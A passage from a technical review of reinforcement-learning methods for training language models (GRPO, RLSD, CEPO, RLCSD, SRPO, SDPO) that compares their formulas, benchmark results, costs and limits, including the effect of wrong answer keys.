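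The teacher's stylistic preferences still affect the average update. Suppose "Wait" is equally common in right and wrong answers. Under GRPO, the gains in the quarter of rollouts that are right cancel the losses in the rest. Under RLSD, with the probabilities in the table, the average is 0.25 × 1.56 − 0.75 × 0.64 = −0.09. "Wait" slowly becomes rarer, even though every update follows the direction set by the checker. This may be why Pan and colleagues saw answers shorten during RLSD training in mathematics.

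### CEPO and RLCSD

Two later methods keep the fixed sign but compare the teacher given a correct hint with the teacher given a wrong one, which removes some of the effect that both hints have on style. CEPO (Heakl et al., May 2026) makes the smaller change. It keeps RLSD's formula but replaces S(y_t) with the probability the teacher assigns to y_t when the teacher's prompt contains a failed rollout's final answer. If no rollout failed, it falls back on RLSD.

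In their runs on image-and-text models, where OPSD and SDPO fell below the untrained models, average accuracy in percent was:

| | Untrained | GRPO | RLSD | CEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 39.7 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.4 | 57.4 | 58.5 | 60.6 |

The paper reports an average of 40.05% for RLSD on the smaller model, but RLSD's five scores average 40.97%. CEPO used five times the learning rate of the other methods, so some of its lead may come from faster learning. The best constant λ tested reached only 41.4% on the smaller model, hardly better than GRPO.

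RLCSD, from Pan and colleagues, adds to the advantage instead of multiplying it. It starts from the contrast *e_t* between correct and wrong hints, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It squashes the contrast into a bounded adjustment, r_t = 0.5 tanh(e_t / 1.3), which always lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. It leaves a token alone if the adjustment is smaller than 0.02 in size. This mask leaves about 20 to 30% of tokens for adjustment.
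3. For those tokens, it adds r_t to the GRPO advantage and stops at zero if the sum would change sign:

$$\tilde A_t = \begin{cases}\max(0,\,A + r_t) & \text{if } A \geq 0,\\ \min(0,\,A + r_t) & \text{if } A < 0.\end{cases}$$

4. It averages the loss separately over the adjusted and unadjusted tokens, and adds the two averages with half weight on the adjusted ones. If a fifth of the tokens are adjusted, each of them counts twice as much as an unadjusted token.

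The earlier contrasts of −0.29 for "Wait" and −1.79 for "16" give adjustments of −0.11 and −0.44. These lower the advantage of "Wait" in a correct rollout from 1.73 to 1.62, and that of "16" in a wrong rollout from −0.58 to −1.02. RLCSD thus penalizes the actual mistake much more heavily than RLSD does. The clamp in step 3 rarely matters, because with eight rollouts, GRPO's advantages are smaller than 0.5 in size only when exactly one rollout is right or exactly one is wrong, and even then only for the other seven.

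Signal quality matters more when the adjustments are larger. Without the wrong hints, "Wait" would have a signal of −2.30 and an adjustment of −0.47, which no longer averages out between right and wrong answers. Pan and colleagues ran this one-sided version on Qwen3-4B, and it scored 74.8% in mathematics, below the untrained model's 75.5%, even though the checker still set every sign. Keeping the contrast but using it directly as the advantage, with no outcome reward, gave 75.7%. The full method scored 78.4%, so both the contrast and the outcome reward are evidently necessary.

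### SRPO: choosing a method for each answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, use the outcome differently, to choose the training method for each rollout. Their method, SRPO, trains on correct rollouts with GRPO and on failed ones with SDPO, as long as there is information to put in the teacher's prompt. In the SDPO part, SRPO gives less weight to positions where the teacher's predictions are spread out. The teacher can still raise the probability of some tokens in a failed answer and lower that of others.

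The split exists because a model that has already answered correctly gains little from imitating a different correct answer. In chemistry, Li and colleagues found that SDPO kept most of its benefit when applied only to failed rollouts, but lowered accuracy and made training unstable when applied only to correct ones.

They trained Qwen3-8B on the four sciences and tool use. These are averages of the best scores reached within each time limit, in percent:

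| | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| SDPO | 64.8 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| SRPO | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.4 |

SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first but did not improve after five hours. The five-hour ranking is the reverse of what Hübotter and colleagues found with the same model, mainly because GRPO reached 68.1% in biology here, compared with 59.9% in their experiments.

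### The RLCSD comparison

Pan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these methods. They trained four models in thinking mode, on mathematics or on logic puzzles, with eight rollouts per question and the same learning rate for every method. The mathematics score averages three competitions with 12 attempts per problem. The puzzle score averages four difficulty levels, three of them harder than the training puzzles, with one attempt each. Each cell gives mathematics and then logic, in percent:

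| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.9 / 47.6 | 75.5 / 60.1 | 76.6 / 59.6 | 77.3 / 56.2 |
| GRPO | 55.1 / 53.1 | 77.0 / 63.1 | 78.6 / 66.0 | 79.0 / 61.2 |
| OPSD | 52.6 / 50.3 | 76.2 / 61.9 | 77.3 / 59.0 | 78.3 / 60.7 |
| SDPO | 48.9 / 52.0 | 74.0 / 62.5 | 76.3 / 66.6 | 77.8 / 61.6 |
| SRPO | 50.5 / 52.8 | 76.7 / 64.2 | 76.9 / 66.4 | 77.6 / 60.8 |
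| RLSD | 52.3 / 51.5 | 75.8 / 66.8 | 77.7 / 68.7 | 78.1 / 59.2 |
| RLCSD | 56.5 / 60.5 | 78.4 / 68.2 | 79.1 / 69.3 | 79.1 / 66.1 |

RLCSD came first in every column, but its lead over GRPO in mathematics is small for the two largest models. With Qwen3-8B the lead is half a point, and on each of the two AIME tests RLCSD got one more answer right out of 360. Its lead on logic puzzles is more convincing, at 3.3 to 7.4 points. On two agent tasks, a household game and a shopping site, RLCSD beat GRPO by less than one point with Qwen3-4B.

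RLCSD's small lead in mathematics also depends on tuning. Pan and colleagues changed its settings one at a time on Qwen3-8B, and nine of the ten variants scored below GRPO's 69.7% on AIME 2025.

The competing methods' scores need caution because they all come from RLCSD's own experiments, which did not always use the methods' original settings. SDPO was trained at a tenth of its usual learning rate. The teacher's prompt contained full reference solutions for both SDPO and RLSD, whereas SDPO originally used the student's own successful attempts and RLSD used only the final answer. Full solutions are the context that most changes a model's style, so this choice may have favoured RLCSD, which was designed to correct for that change.

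Pan's and Heakl's groups, neither of which invented RLSD, have compared it with GRPO. In mathematics, GRPO beat RLSD, OPSD, SDPO and SRPO on all four of Pan's models. On the logic puzzles, RLSD beat GRPO on two of those models and trailed it on the other two. On Heakl's two image-and-text models, RLSD matched GRPO on one and led by a point on the other. RLSD's original lead of 2.3 points has therefore not carried over reliably.

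The extra computation is modest. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, a training step took 759 seconds with GRPO, 813 with RLSD and 892 with RLCSD. SDPO, SRPO and OPSD took 961 to 1,036 seconds, probably because they compare many vocabulary entries at each position.

### When the checker is wrong

Letting the outcome set the sign helps only if the checker is right. Zhai and Chen (2026), in *Teach Me After You Learn It*, audited the science questions that Hübotter's and Li's groups used. About 27% of the physics training items needed correction or removal, compared with less than 4% in the other three sciences combined. If an item's answer key is wrong, an anchored method penalizes every token of a correct solution, and the teacher can't reverse the error. Wrong answer keys also affect SDPO, because it puts the answers that passed the check into the teacher's prompt.

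Zhai and Chen's own method, LEAD, also preserves the sign of GRPO's advantage. Its teacher first takes a trial GRPO step on half of the rollouts and then rates the tokens of the other half. A token's update grows when the teacher and the outcome both favour it, and shrinks when they disagree. On cleaned data, Zhai and Chen report that LEAD had the best average on the subjects each model trained on and scored close to GRPO on other subjects.

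### Questions that every rollout fails

Because the verified outcome sets the direction of their updates, RLSD, CEPO and RLCSD, like GRPO, learn nothing from a question if all eight rollouts fail. SRPO has the same limitation if its teacher relies on successful rollouts. SDPO can still learn from such a question if the environment returns an error message.

Hübotter and colleagues tested this by training on a single question until the model solved it, which they call test-time self-distillation. Qwen3-8B writes 16 programs, SDPO updates the weights using the feedback on each, and the cycle repeats. They compared this with sampling independent answers from the unchanged model, and with a long conversation in which the feedback stays in the prompt. The table shows the chance of finding a solution within 2,750 attempts, in percent:

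| | Independent samples | Conversation | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 hard questions | 72.3 | 68.4 | 78 |
| 9 very hard questions | 41.5 | 35.6 | 53.2 |

On a very hard question, 64 independent samples contain a solution less than 3% of the time. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative to reach a 22% chance of success on these questions. The test set includes only questions that at least one of the three methods solved, which raises all the rates. It has only nine questions, so the 12-point gap at the full budget is also fragile. SDPO alone solved one of the nine, after 321 attempts, and that question could account for up to 11 of the 12 points. Counting attempts leaves out the compute used for weight updates.

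Still, the self-teacher's corrections moved the student towards a solution over many rounds, which outcome rewards can't do on questions this hard. Before training, the self-teacher almost never solved these questions itself, and its measured accuracy was zero on 78% of them. Drift is also less of a concern here, because the altered copy of the model can be discarded once it has found the program.

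### Which method for which task

Letting the verified outcome set the direction is the better choice for long mathematical reasoning, as long as the checker is reliable and the model solves some of the problems. GRPO alone is a strong option in that setting. RLCSD may improve on it slightly, and the logic results suggest that it helps more on puzzles harder than those in training.

SDPO is attractive for short science questions when training time is limited, because it learns quickly. With Qwen3-8B, it still led GRPO in chemistry after ten hours, 80.6% to 78.9%. SRPO's split looks better for longer runs across subjects, although its advantage disappeared in mathematics.

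The best case for using SDPO without an anchor is programming problems that the model rarely solves. A possible compromise is a weighted sum of the outcome advantage and the teacher's signal, which keeps some of the teacher's signal when every outcome advantage is zero. It helped the smallest model. But Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model trained with SDPO may learn nothing from uninformative or misleading feedback.

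Many tasks, such as writing in a certain tone or giving open-ended advice, have no checker, so none of the anchored methods can run on them without a substitute score. A second model could act as judge, but its errors would then set the direction of every update. Self-distillation doesn't need a score if someone can supply the right context, and the evidence for it is strongest when that context is a shared instruction, such as a system prompt. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether written feedback on individual answers would be enough.
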